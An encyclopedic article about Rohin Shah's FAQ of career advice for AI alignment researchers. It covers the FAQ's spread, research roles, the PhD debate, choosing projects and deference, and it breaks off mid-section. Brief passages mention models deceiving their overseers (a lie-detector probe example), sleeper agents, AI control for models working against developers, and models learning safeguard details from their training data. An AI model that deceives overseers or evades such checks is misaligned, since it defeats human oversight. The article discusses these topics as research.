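# Rohin Shah's "FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers"

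## What the page is and how it reached newcomers

"FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers" is a page of career and research advice that Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, put on his personal website in January 2021. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, including when the systems become very capable. Newcomers kept asking Shah the same questions, so he collected his answers in one place. Some beginners have probably read part of the page without visiting it, because a widely linked 2022 guide reproduces its account of the jobs in the field.

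Shah defines alignment fairly narrowly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he described an alignment failure as a case where a system competently does something its designers did not want. An example would be an assistant built to schedule calendar events that also starts sending emails its user never asked for. If a terrorist builds a system to bomb a city and it does so, alignment has not failed on Shah's definition, because the system did what its designer intended. Other people use "alignment" to mean all of AI safety and would count the bombing as a failure too.

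He also distinguishes intent alignment (what a system is trying to do) from impact alignment (what it does). A system that launches nuclear weapons because it mistakenly believes the button brings happiness fails only on impact. Shah says people ultimately care about impact, but he organises his own work around intent because he thinks a system's aims and its competence are separate research problems. The FAQ's account of jobs is similarly narrow, covering direct technical research but leaving out policy and work to build up the field.

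### A field with no standard way in

Shah told the Future of Life Institute that the field had "a few hundred researchers at most". Charlie Rogers-Smith, who wrote the 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, said that there were few alignment jobs, that competition for machine learning jobs in general was stiff, and that mentors were so scarce that he expected most people to find good mentorship outside alignment. Conceptual research, which relies on argument and some mathematics more than on experiments, was the least organised part of the field. It was spread across some academics, some independent researchers living on grants, a few people at DeepMind and a handful of small institutes.

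Newcomers could learn the field by reading, but it was hard to know which work to believe. The literature was small compared with that of mathematics or theoretical physics, and Rogers-Smith thought some months of full-time study would cover it. Much of it appeared on blogs and forums. Shah defended this practice on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, because a blog post can put an idea into discussion within days, while a machine learning paper takes months. He granted that non-experts have a hard time telling which posts are good. Newcomers couldn't rely on a consensus either, because according to Rogers-Smith, most researchers thought that most alignment work other than their own was somewhere between useless and harmful.

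Organised training was only starting to appear. By mid-2022 Rogers-Smith could send people to AGI Safety Fundamentals, an eight-week seminar programme taking about five hours a week; a competitive coding bootcamp at the research organisation Redwood Research; and a scheme that paired aspiring theorists with mentors. Someone who missed out on these, or who came along a year earlier, could still write to a researcher for advice, and Shah was an obvious person to ask.

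### Who was answering

Shah began his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the start of his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had spent several years not really agreeing with the case for AI safety, partly because it sounded so far-fetched, and that he read his first alignment paper in September 2017. He therefore had a little over three years in the field when he published the FAQ. According to his forum biography, he had also run student groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible.

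People knew him for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. He said on TalkRL that people at CHAI could not keep up with new papers, so someone suggested a rota for finding them each week and emailing the links to everyone. Shah was already doing the search and offered to take on the whole job. After a few weeks he began adding a sentence on what each paper was about and who might want to read it, and later he wrote summaries long enough that most colleagues could skip the paper. They told him to make the newsletter public. He tested it internally for another three or four weeks before releasing it, and he thinks it took ten to fifteen public issues to settle down.

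Shah's newsletter is the best reason to take his career advice seriously. Few people had read as widely across the field every week, including work they had no stake in. The newsletter was also a teaching tool. Rogers-Smith suggested that beginners orient themselves by reading the highlights of the last twenty to fifty issues, which would take about ten hours.

Shah's view of the danger was moderate. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed at roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (those who give special weight to the far future) did nothing more to prevent it. Two years later he told the Future of Life Institute that the chance of extinction from a failure of intent alignment was about 5%, or 10% without longtermists' work on the problem, but warned that the methods behind such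 numbers are arbitrary. He thought the work was clearly worth doing and disagreed with people who were sure of doom. He also thought there was time to train for it, so a reader who expects catastrophe within a few years would want to discount some of the advice that takes longer to follow.

By November 2021 Shah was a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team. He now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can replace people at most economically valuable work.) His concerns have changed with his job. In Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah argues that getting safety work done inside a company with competing constraints is now harder than deciding what work to do. Readers who find the FAQ today may give it more weight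 because of his current post, but he first published it well before he held that post, for people who had yet to choose a first project.

### The questions and the dates

Other people have quoted three of the questions word for word: "What skills will I learn from a PhD?", "How should I read things efficiently?" and "How can I do good AI alignment research?" Shah also described the kinds of job in the field, including research leads, who choose and direct projects, and research contributors, who carry them out. An abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography entry for Shah's *FAQ* (2021) lists further topics, including how people learn research skills without a doctorate and whether someone who starts by carrying out projects can later lead them. Rogers-Smith recommended the page to anyone considering a PhD and told readers to find two of the questions by searching for their wording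 with Ctrl+F. That suggests a long single page, which people consult for the answer they need.

Shah's homepage dates the FAQ 3 January 2021, and Stafforini's entry dates it 4 January. The text seems to have changed since then, which matters more than the one-day difference.

The evidence for this is in the passages that Rogers-Smith copied. In one sentence, which begins "In April 2022", the writer says he could name ten people without PhDs who were doing the work of research leads and clearly deserved funding. Another passage has a note that, as of May 2022, a certain kind of theoretical job existed only at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. The May note is in square brackets, which Rogers-Smith seems to have used to mark his own insertions (he added "Anthropic" beside "OpenAI" the same way), so May 2022 is probably when he checked the claim. The April sentence has no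 brackets, but Rogers-Smith described the list as "almost all copied", so the "I" in that sentence could be Shah or Rogers-Smith.

The bibliography's abstract makes Shah the more likely source. An AI model wrote it, so its details call for some caution, but it summarizes the FAQ rather than the guide, and it too mentions several research leads without PhDs and names ARC as the exception. Paul Christiano announced ARC only in April 2021, three months after the date on the page, so Shah must have revised the text at least once, quite possibly in the spring of 2022. Anyone who quotes the FAQ as Shah's advice from January 2021 may therefore be quoting text written more than a year later.

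The same abstract has "research helper" where Rogers-Smith has "research contributor". The model may have paraphrased, or Shah may have renamed the role, but it is at least as likely that Rogers-Smith changed the word while copying. This small difference is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of passages that come through him.

### From one page to many

Rogers-Smith credited Shah at the top of the list of roles and named six other people whose material he had also copied. He also thanked Shah for feedback, so Shah evidently knew about the project. The finished guide is far longer than the list and also covers topics such as learning to program, applying for grants and avoiding burnout. Most of that additional material is not Shah's. Rogers-Smith apologised several times for not knowing much about theoretical research, so the guide relies more on the copied descriptions in that area.

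The guide went up on the Effective Altruism Forum and, on 4 June 2022, on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post. It received a modest 69 points there, but people have kept linking to it. The forum's list of posts and comments that link to the guide has more than forty entries, though some are the same piece posted on two sites, and the latest date from June 2026. One entry is a July 2022 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah's own digest, which sent readers to a guide that contained his text. A commenter also noticed that 80,000 Hours had based its career review of technical safety research on the guide. That would extend Shah's influence to the review, though it is unclear how much of his wording the review kept.

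Rogers-Smith released the guide under a licence that lets others adapt it if they give credit, and BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, did so. Its audio edition credits Rogers-Smith, "with minor updates by Adam Jones". At the very start, the updated version refers readers who do not know the arguments for alignment work to BlueDot's own alignment course instead of the essays by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Richard Ngo recommended in the original. If the other updates were as minor as the credit suggests, the list of roles is still included.

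Copying is therefore the best-documented way Shah's text spread, directly in the guide and probably indirectly in BlueDot's edition. Links to the FAQ are also easy to find. *How can I do conceptual, mathematical, or philosophical work on AI alignment?*, an answer page for beginners, includes it in a short list of helpful guides. In September 2026, Shah still used his homepage to ask people with career questions to read the FAQ first.

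BlueDot had Rogers-Smith's adaptation narrated for its course programme, AI Safety Fundamentals, but there is no comparable evidence of a teacher assigning Shah's page. When TalkRL asked Shah where people new to the ideas should begin, he named several books and series of posts, then told listeners to ignore all of them and work through the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. He did not mention the FAQ, though the question was about learning the subject, not careers.

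These routes overlap, which could easily mislead a beginner. The answer page just mentioned recommends both Rogers-Smith's guide and Shah's FAQ, which give the same account of the field's jobs. Someone who reads both may think two people reached that account independently. It comes from one researcher, so finding it twice is not additional evidence that it is right.

Links and copies are also weak evidence that the advice helped anyone. The closest thing to testimony is the comments under Rogers-Smith's guide, which are about the whole guide rather than Shah's share of it. Most of the commenters were grateful. An early undergraduate wished the guide had existed a year sooner. A chemistry student who was seriously thinking of abandoning a degree for alignment was glad to have it, which gives some idea of the decisions people were making while reading such pages.

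Two commenters had complaints. One was alarmed that the guide called working at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic a safe bet when these companies were leading the race to build more capable systems. That advice appears in Rogers-Smith's discussion of where to work, outside the list he took from Shah. The other commenter wanted two more kinds of worker on the list of roles, which is part of the copied text. One was social scientists, because research on truthful AI soon runs into old questions about what counts as acceptable evidence. The other was people who know how to recruit, train and manage the human labellers whose judgements researchers use to evaluate models.

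## Research roles, the skills they need and the case for a PhD

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* lists six roles, and this commenter wanted to add to them. Shah sorted most of the roles by whether the work is theoretical or empirical and by whether a person mainly chooses projects or mainly carries them out. Professors and software engineers have their own entries.

| Role | Main task | Skills | PhD |
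|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical research lead | Propose and lead projects that take a lot of thinking and writing and perhaps a little programming | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste; strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful but not necessary |
| Theoretical research contributor | Rare job, available only at the Alignment Research Center as of May 2022 | No list; readers should see the center's hiring post | No information |
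| Empirical research lead | Propose and lead projects that achieve or explain something new with current machine learning systems | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning; moderate programming and engineering | Not strictly necessary, but most leads have one |
| Empirical research contributor | Work in a team on projects that other people propose | Strong programming; moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment; usually strong machine learning engineering | Not necessary |
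| Professor | Lead a research agenda, mentor graduate students, teach | Strong research taste; strong knowledge of AI; moderate technical communication | Necessary |
| Software engineer | Build frameworks for very large neural networks; clean up code so that experiments run faster | Strong software engineering | No information |

Research taste is the ability to judge which research questions are worth pursuing. Theorists need the most of it because they get so little feedback from reality. Experiments often expose a bad idea, but a theorist can go on refining one for a long time. Theoretical work can be mathematical or conceptual. Mathematical work tends to end in a proof or a new formal framework, while conceptual work is closer to philosophy and uses mathematics as one way to tell whether a problem has been solved.

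In the two main empirical roles, leads need strong research taste and moderate programming skill, and contributors need the reverse. Every research role requires some taste. Shah recommends the software engineering role only to people who already have the skills, can gain them quickly, or think they could become world-class at it but not at any other role on the list.

### Why Shah separates leads from contributors

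Shah distinguishes leads, whom employers mainly expect to choose and direct projects well, from contributors, whom they mainly expect to execute quickly. He says the two activities can't be fully separated, since a lead has to be able to execute and a contributor constantly has to decide what to try next.

Not all employers distinguish scientists from engineers. In the copied text, DeepMind has separate titles, Research Scientist and Research Engineer, while OpenAI calls everyone a "Member of Technical Staff". An engineer at DeepMind could lead a project after persuading a manager and some collaborators that it was worth doing, but DeepMind expected scientists to do this. Rogers-Smith thought the distinction was disappearing at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because they cared less about the prestige of a PhD and partly because their research relied more on large-scale engineering than on finding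 new directions.

Shah keeps the distinction anyway because, as far as he could tell, people with PhDs tended to fill the lead roles. A newcomer choosing between the two roles is therefore also deciding whether to spend about five years on a doctorate.

That decision can wait a little because, as Rogers-Smith pointed out, both empirical roles start with learning basic deep learning, implementing some models and getting some research experience. He also offered rough tests of fit. DeepMind had said it would probably want to interview an aspiring research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. An aspiring lead who wanted a decent chance at a top-20 PhD programme needed, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

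How easily a contributor can become a lead is less clear. Rogers-Smith considered a gradual transition possible, though an engineer has less time for research than a PhD student. The abstract of Shah's page describes the move as possible but relatively uncommon. An AI wrote that abstract, so it is weak evidence of what Shah himself wrote.

### The argument for a PhD

Shah observed that most people who end up choosing and leading research projects have PhDs. DeepMind required one for its research scientists, but Shah saw the same pattern at organisations with no such rule. He concluded that PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn by other routes. Rogers-Smith turned this into advice, calling a PhD the default path for anyone who wants to be a research lead.

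The comparison with other organisations is useful, but it shows only that a doctorate is not formally required. Hiring managers may still favour candidates who have one, and a doctorate also brings contacts and published papers that help someone get a lead role.

Selection is a bigger problem for the inference. Good programmes admit people who have already published, so their students were promising researchers before they started. Suppose 100 applicants would become capable leads wherever they trained, and universities admit 80 of them. Four in five of those leads would then have a PhD even if doctoral training taught them nothing, so we can't conclude from the share of leads with PhDs that the training helps. It would help more to know how often people with similar records become good leads with and without a PhD, but Shah had no such figures.

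A remark from April 2022, probably by Shah, about ten research leads without PhDs qualifies the argument for getting one. Ten is a fair number in so small a field. The writer added that a PhD could still have been the better choice for several of them, who might plausibly do much better work in five years if they got one.

According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the heads of Google's and Anthropic's interpretability teams, which study what goes on inside AI models, also have no graduate degrees. Such cases show that a PhD isn't necessary, but they don't rule out that it helps, because exceptional people may do well by any route.

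### What does a PhD cause?

*What's the causal effect of a PhD?* came out on 5 June 2022, the day after Rogers-Smith's guide appeared on LessWrong. In it, the forum user technicalities, who also appears in the thread as Gavin, said he was in graduate school mainly to acquire research taste. He thought that whether a PhD improves taste depends entirely on the advisor's taste and availability. He put the chance of improvement at about 70% given a good advisor, and about 20% without that condition.

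The two figures imply that most students don't have a good advisor. If 70% of students with good advisors improve but only 20% of all students do, at most two in seven students can have a good advisor, even if none of the others improve.

Shah replied that the advisor might not be the only thing that matters. Students also often talk with other students and get feedback from them, and they try many ideas quickly and see how they turn out. He mentioned learning by osmosis from reading papers too, but was a bit sceptical of it. He gave about 95% for both questions he was asked, but only for the claim that a PhD improves taste at all, and for someone who goes to Berkeley straight from an undergraduate or master's degree. He said he wasn't very familiar with other universities.

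Technicalities agreed about Berkeley and explained that he had been assuming, without saying so, something like the world's top 200 universities. The gap between 20% and 95% is therefore partly a difference in which students the two men had in mind. Almost anyone who spends five years on research at Berkeley will improve somewhat, so a better bar is the one he then suggested: whether a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work fitted around a full-time job. Unfortunately, neither of them put a probability on that, though it is much closer to the choice a newcomer faces.

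Marius Hobbhahn, who was doing a PhD at the time, disputed the last step of Shah's argument. He agreed that a doctorate teaches people to understand a topic deeply and to keep working on a problem without anyone to ask, but he thought people could learn most of these skills elsewhere "with less suffering". He recommended applying for research jobs in industry by default, except for people who want to become professors.

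All of this was opinion from people with some experience of doctoral programmes. Technicalities half-seriously proposed an experiment in which people undecided about accepting a graduate place would choose at random. He called the idea slow and daft and asked for something better, preferably existing evidence, but nobody in the thread supplied any.

### Mentors and supervisors

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a later post by Adam Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, gives the fullest defence of the PhD. It uses Shah's term "research lead" and mainly reflects Gleave's opinions. It also explains how a PhD might teach taste. Testing an idea by experiment can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising it is, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback every week. Over time the student learns to predict what the mentor will say,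 then what other good researchers will say, and eventually begins to disagree with them for good reasons.

By this account, the alternatives to a PhD look worse. Independent researchers usually have no mentor, and Gleave and colleagues thought most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Contributors in industry become good engineers faster than PhD students do, but their managers often set the agenda, so they get little practice at choosing what to work on. The post recommends that some future research leads start with a year or two in a contributor job, but warns that the later pay cut will hurt.

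This argument is better than the one based on how many leads have PhDs, because it identifies a cause that readers can check. But a university doesn't guarantee that cause, which is good mentoring and freedom to choose projects. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Should you do a PhD* warns that some supervisors decide which projects their students do, which puts those students in much the same position as Gleave's engineer in industry. Gleave and colleagues accept the point, and judge that a machine learning engineer at a top AI safety nonprofit is probably better off than a PhD student in a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. Rogers-Smith had also said that mentorship from a great researcher and a good environment to practise in matter most.

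A commenter under Gleave's post went further, arguing that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under an advisor who isn't both honest and good at research. Someone replied in defence of ordinary doctoral training, arguing that even a middling programme drills students in comparing results against a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. They said safety research by people without such training lacked these habits remarkably often. They also conceded that most students of poor advisors might turn out fine because of who gets admitted, which is the same selection problem.

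Gleave and colleagues also concede that a PhD is excellent training in predicting how a project will turn out but does very little to help students judge whether the result would matter for safety. This gap matters for Shah's argument because his research leads need to judge both. A student in an ordinary machine learning department would have to learn to judge relevance to safety elsewhere, for instance at safety workshops or on an internship with a safety team.

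Gleave and colleagues say good mentors are also scarce, because few people can both teach research judgement and spare the time. One commenter disagreed, pointing to the many researchers who volunteer for MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors. Another replied that those mentorships are short and that research judgement probably takes years to develop. If that is right, the main attraction of a PhD is that someone is obliged to keep mentoring the student for several years.

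The drawback of a PhD is the time it takes. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training a research lead takes around five years, which looks poor if AI is going to transform the world within five years and much better if it takes ten. A commenter noted that "within ten years" could also mean next year. Another replied that tripling the quality of one's research could justify halving the time spent on it. Over ten years, someone who trained for the first five would then do the equivalent of fifteen years' work at the old standard, compared with ten for someone who started at once. Students who work on safety during the PhD also lose less time.

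This doesn't make a PhD the right choice for most people in the field, and Gleave doesn't say it is. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* likewise lists engineering and operations alongside research as ways to make a difference. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* gives the narrower advice that has lasted. It tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical contributor roles right away, and says that people who could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD are on track to become leads. It thanks both Shah and Gleave, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

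### When AI agents do the contributor's work

Shah drew his distinction when people did nearly all the work of carrying out research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were speeding up AI research and where their performance was still uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

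By Shah's definition, a task that takes a few hours and was chosen by somebody else is a contributor's task. This doesn't mean that agents can replace 46% of contributors, because researchers decide what to hand over and presumably favour work that agents can manage. A contributor's week also includes much longer jobs and many small decisions about what to try next. The poor results on inference code suggest that excellent engineers still have plenty to do.

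Leads can't assume that choosing projects will stay a human job either. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were working on a specific research question, they typically brought their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request called for more expertise. The scientists came from seven fields and had enrolled in an OpenAI plan for academics, so alignment researchers may behave differently.

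The implications for careers are inferred from evidence that is only weeks old. Being fast at well-defined tasks is probably becoming a less secure basis for a career. The moderate taste that Shah asked of contributors is probably becoming more important, because somebody has to decide what the agents should do and notice when they do it badly. A contributor's job would then become more like a junior lead's.

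It doesn't follow that more people should do PhDs. If agents cut a six-month test of an idea to a few weeks, researchers can learn from many more of their own mistakes and lose less by working without a mentor. Gleave and colleagues already thought this loss might be modest in fields where experiments give fast feedback. Access to agents also matters. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Few university departments could pay for that, so a prospective student now has good reason to ask a supervisor about the computing budget as well as the mentoring.

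## How to read and how to choose projects

For advice on reading efficiently, Rogers-Smith referred people to Shah's answer and added his own rule that they should usually either skim a paper or work to understand it deeply, and avoid anything in between. This is presumably because a skim is enough to show whether a paper matters, while a half-careful reading takes hours and still leaves the reader unable to use it.

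Rogers-Smith also suggested checking the Alignment Newsletter's database for a summary before opening a paper, and reading with a question in mind, such as why people think interpretability is important. He recommended reading ten or more of the main papers in a subfield where someone hopes to work, and stopping when further reading adds little. He thought that 500 hours of active reading would help a person a lot in developing views on alignment, provided they enjoyed it. But he warned people competing for machine learning PhD places that they would need much of that time for research.

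Shah had read about that much. *Want to be an expert?*, by the productivity coach Lynette Bye (2021), quotes him as spending about half his time on other people's work during his first six months in the field, or roughly 520 hours at forty hours a week. He later thought 70–80% of his time would have been better. He was already well into a PhD, so this was easier for him than for someone still trying to get into one. He also summarised well over a thousand articles for the newsletter, which he thought forced him to learn what was important and what he could ignore. Beginners can do this on a smaller scale by writing a few lines on why each paper matters.

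This reading made it easier to choose projects. Shah told Bye that the hard part was building a picture of how AI works, how it is likely to progress and how the problems people worry about relate to each other. Once he had that, it was relatively obvious where someone could usefully step in, and he had never found it very hard to work out how a given piece of work might help.

### Shah's complaint about projects

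Shah thought most researchers spent too little time asking how their work would help. They entered an area, looked at what others were doing, and spent minutes or perhaps hours thinking about why those others might be doing it. He thought this was a fine way to start and had done it himself. But as far as he could tell, people then carried on for years without looking for flaws or gaps in their theory of change, their step-by-step account of how the work leads to the outcome they want. He expected this to make much of their work "orders of magnitude less useful than it could be".

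Readers of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* could easily take this passage for an extract from the FAQ, because the guide prints it just after telling them to look up "How can I do good AI alignment research?" there. It more probably comes from an interview. The earliest dated copy is in Bye's post of 4 December 2021, eleven months after the FAQ went up. When a commenter asked about sources, Bye said the material on Shah came from conversations and interviews, with perhaps a bit from the FAQ. Bye also printed the passage in a collection of advice from interviews, under the heading "Backchain". (Back-chaining means starting from the outcome one wants and working back to what to do now.)

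Shah was reporting an impression and gave no count of the projects he had in mind. His claim about lost value is easier to defend than his claim about how common the problem is. If a project helps only when several assumptions are all true, and one is almost certainly false, the project loses nearly all its value however well it is carried out. But Shah could see what people were working on more easily than why, so he might have mistaken someone who had thought hard and reached a conclusion he disagreed with for someone who hadn't thought at all. That mistake would be easy to make in a field where most researchers think little of each other's work. Still, his reading for the newsletter gives his impression some weight.

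Even a careful theory of change can go out of date. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah said that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding alignment papers and forum posts to the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. By the time of the interview, he said, researchers leaned toward filtering such text out, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI, or learn details of the safeguards it would face. Someone who started collecting this data in 2023 without revisiting the question might have spent two years on something that many colleagues now wanted to avoid.

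### From project to outcome

Shah's remark suggests a procedure for choosing projects, though he doesn't give one himself. Someone choosing a project can write down the outcome they want and list what has to be true for the project to bring it about. They can then pick the claim they trust least and ask whether the project would test or strengthen it. If it wouldn't, they should change or drop the project.

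Bye gives an example from outside AI. Someone planned to make online mental health support more accessible, because many people suffer without getting help that already exists. Bye searched for "mental health app" in Google's app store, got 251 results, and asked why those apps hadn't solved the problem. Perhaps people hadn't heard of them, or perhaps they didn't work. A minute's search cast doubt on the assumption that people lacked access.

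Suppose an interpretability student has a lie detector for language models. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model runs. It does well on lies about trivia, and the student plans to spend six months improving it. The student wants an AI company to catch a model deceiving its overseers before the model does serious harm.

| What has to be true | Student's guess, if the rows above hold |
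|---|---|
| The probe can reliably detect lies about trivia | 90% |
| It also detects lies a model tells for its own ends during long tasks | 10% |
| It catches lies that a reader of the model's output and written reasoning would miss | 50% |
| A company runs it on a deployed model and acts on its warnings | 40% |

Multiplying these gives a 1.8% chance that everything works. If six months of work on trivia raised the 90% to 99%, the total would rise to about 2%. If the student instead found a way to raise the 10% to 30%, the total would triple to 5.4%. These numbers are made up, and a real student's guesses would also be very rough, but with almost any plausible numbers, the student was planning to improve the part that already worked.

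A better project would be to build some long tasks in which a model sometimes deceives people without being told to, and to try the existing probe on those tasks. If the probe fails, the student finds out in weeks and can look for a different signal. If several signals fail, the student should probably drop the idea. Students would do better to work wherever their effort could raise the total most, which isn't always on the least likely claim. For example, a student who thought adoption by a company was the weakest point might have no way to change that.

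The LessWrong post *Common advice 3 asking why one more time* points out that this kind of questioning could go on forever, because every explanation rests on others, and that anyone who keeps asking ends up doing philosophy of science instead of research. It recommends asking "why" once more than one normally would. It also warns that pressing a new collaborator for a third layer of reasons can come across as distrust, so it helps to say that the aim is to test a plan one already thinks is strong.

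Some doubtful claims can only be settled by experiment. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate concepts that people can read, were the biggest bet in interpretability. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, they haven't lived up to initial expectations, while simple probes have proved surprisingly effective. Anyone could have written down beforehand that sparse autoencoders would need to beat simpler tools, but it took experiments to find out whether they did. A written theory of change is probably most useful for deciding which experiment to run first.

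Shah once finished a project even after deciding that the approach probably wouldn't work, because finished projects are sometimes useful in unexpected ways, and because other people could at least learn from the write-up not to try the same thing. That makes sense when two weeks of work remain, but a year would be a long time to spend on warning people.

Beginners may also want a different outcome, which is to become better researchers. Rogers-Smith told people doing their first research projects not to worry about whether the work helped with alignment, and to choose a topic their supervisor found interesting so that they would get plenty of feedback. The claim to check is then whether the supervisor has time for them. But Rogers-Smith worried about people who build skills for a couple of years and never move on to the most valuable work they could do, because it is easy for them to persuade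 themselves that their current work is helping. He thought this could happen even on a safety team.

### Ideas or execution?

Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher who has worked at Anthropic, is more willing to start from what other people are already doing. In an interview about choosing projects, he recommended what he called a forward-chaining approach, which means finding a research agenda that already looks promising and doing the next pieces of work on it quickly and well. He thought some agendas were at least somewhat promising but had too few people working on them, or almost none, and that a newcomer could realistically help double the amount of good work on one.

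Perez later added caveats. He said forward-chaining was controversial among people on the Alignment Forum, though less so among machine learning researchers, and that people shouldn't use it if they thought the existing agendas were unpromising or already had too many people working on them. He was also enthusiastic about back-chaining and had used it himself, for instance in his work on sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a particular trigger sets off bad behaviour. His bluntest caveat was that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. The same test is sensible for Shah's advice.

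Perez guessed that part of the disagreement was about what holds alignment back. If the field lacks good ideas, another person working on a mediocre agenda adds little, so it's worth spending months looking for a better one. Those months are mostly a delay if the field already has good ideas that nobody has time to test. The answer may well vary by agenda, and a newcomer can get some evidence by asking the people who run one which experiments they want done but can't get to. A long, specific list is a good sign that they need help, though it doesn't show that the agenda will work.

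In practice, someone can follow both men's advice. A research contributor could join an agenda because its next experiments look useful, then review its theory of change every few months and leave if the theory no longer holds up. Shah's complaint was mainly about people who never do that review. Research leads need to think more about the theory of change before they start, since their conclusions affect how other people spend their time.

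Coding agents may weaken Perez's case by making experiments easier to run. Shah's recent experience suggests otherwise, at least for safety work inside a large company.

### Getting the work used

In the interview with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Shah explained why he now finds it harder to get safety work done at Google DeepMind than to decide what to do. His team has plenty of ideas, but the company has to produce a single set of model weights for Gemini, running on a single serving system. Shah guessed that it had to satisfy about a hundred requirements at once, including following instructions, running fast, speaking several languages and being safe. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage one of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

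This has changed who he wants to hire. He told Wiblin that over the past year or two his team had come to need more people who would do the obvious useful thing and get it into the product, compared with people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. In practice, this means more software engineering relative to machine learning research. He still wanted conceptual ability and research taste, partly because the team has to build good tests of whether a safety measure works and avoid tuning the measure to the tests.

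Shah also advised researchers outside AI companies to treat the companies as apathetic, rather than as the opponents they often assume them to be. He believes the companies do care about safety, but they are busy and can take on few changes. An outsider should therefore spell out exactly what the company needs to do and why it won't harm the other things the company cares about. For the student's lie detector, the research would include making the case for adoption. It helps that the probe doesn't change the model's weights, but the student would still want to measure how much it slows the model down and how often it raises false alarms.

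Shah said the outside work most useful to his team was Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they may be working against their developers. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models. Redwood added a distinction between models that developers trust and models they don't, and a way to compare set-ups for both safety and usefulness. A company can use that comparison to decide which set-up to adopt, so the research addressed a question its readers faced.

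This mostly adds a step to the older advice. Shah used to complain that people didn't check whether their work led to the outcome they wanted, and a safety method that no company uses usually won't achieve that outcome. But it changes how much effort to put into finding the best possible project. On a team with many good ideas and room for only a few, a decent idea that gets into the product is worth more than an excellent one that doesn't. Shah was describing one team at a very large company, and he was hiring for it. A student or a small nonprofit may not have the same backlog of ideas.

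The revision also depends on his optimism about ordinary alignment research, in which researchers identify problems in current models, forecast problems in the next few, and fix them with fairly normal machine learning methods. If that is enough, getting the obvious fixes into products is a very good use of time. Someone who expects those methods to fail on much more capable systems would see far less value in getting them adopted, and should still put most of their effort into finding better ideas.

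## When to form your own views and when to defer

How much a newcomer should invest in finding better ideas depends partly on how hard alignment is, and few newcomers have worked that out for themselves. They mostly believe what researchers they respect believe. This is deference, which means adopting a belief or plan because people one trusts hold it. The alternative is an inside view, a belief that someone reaches through their own model of the question. (Forecasters use the same phrase for an intuitive guess that ignores how often similar things have happened, which is a different idea.)

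An all-things-considered view is what someone believes after weighing other people's opinions along with their own model. Shah's 2019 guess of roughly 90% that AI would not wipe people out was an inside view, because AI Impacts recorded it as his guess before he took other researchers' opinions into account. If colleagues he respected had said 50%, his all-things-considered view might have been 80%, which would not have contradicted his inside view of 90%.

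Everyone's inside view depends partly on deferring to other people. Shah has said that he has an inside view about a method of forecasting AI by comparison with the human brain, but that he never looked into the data behind Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and takes other people's word for it.

Arguments about deference often confuse whether a research agenda is worthwhile with how to make good decisions within it. An interpretability researcher can trust other people's judgement that interpretability matters, but still has to decide which experiments to run and which results to doubt. A pure mathematician can make these kinds of decisions well without an opinion on whether the theorem will help anyone.

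### Shah's argument about research

Shah thinks researchers need inside views because they make research better, whether or not they make beliefs more accurate. He explained this in a comment on a post by Neel Nanda, where he quoted an earlier passage. The passage very probably comes from the FAQ, because he said he was quoting himself and talked about editing "that section", and because *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* refers readers who want to form their own views to the FAQ's answer on doing good research.

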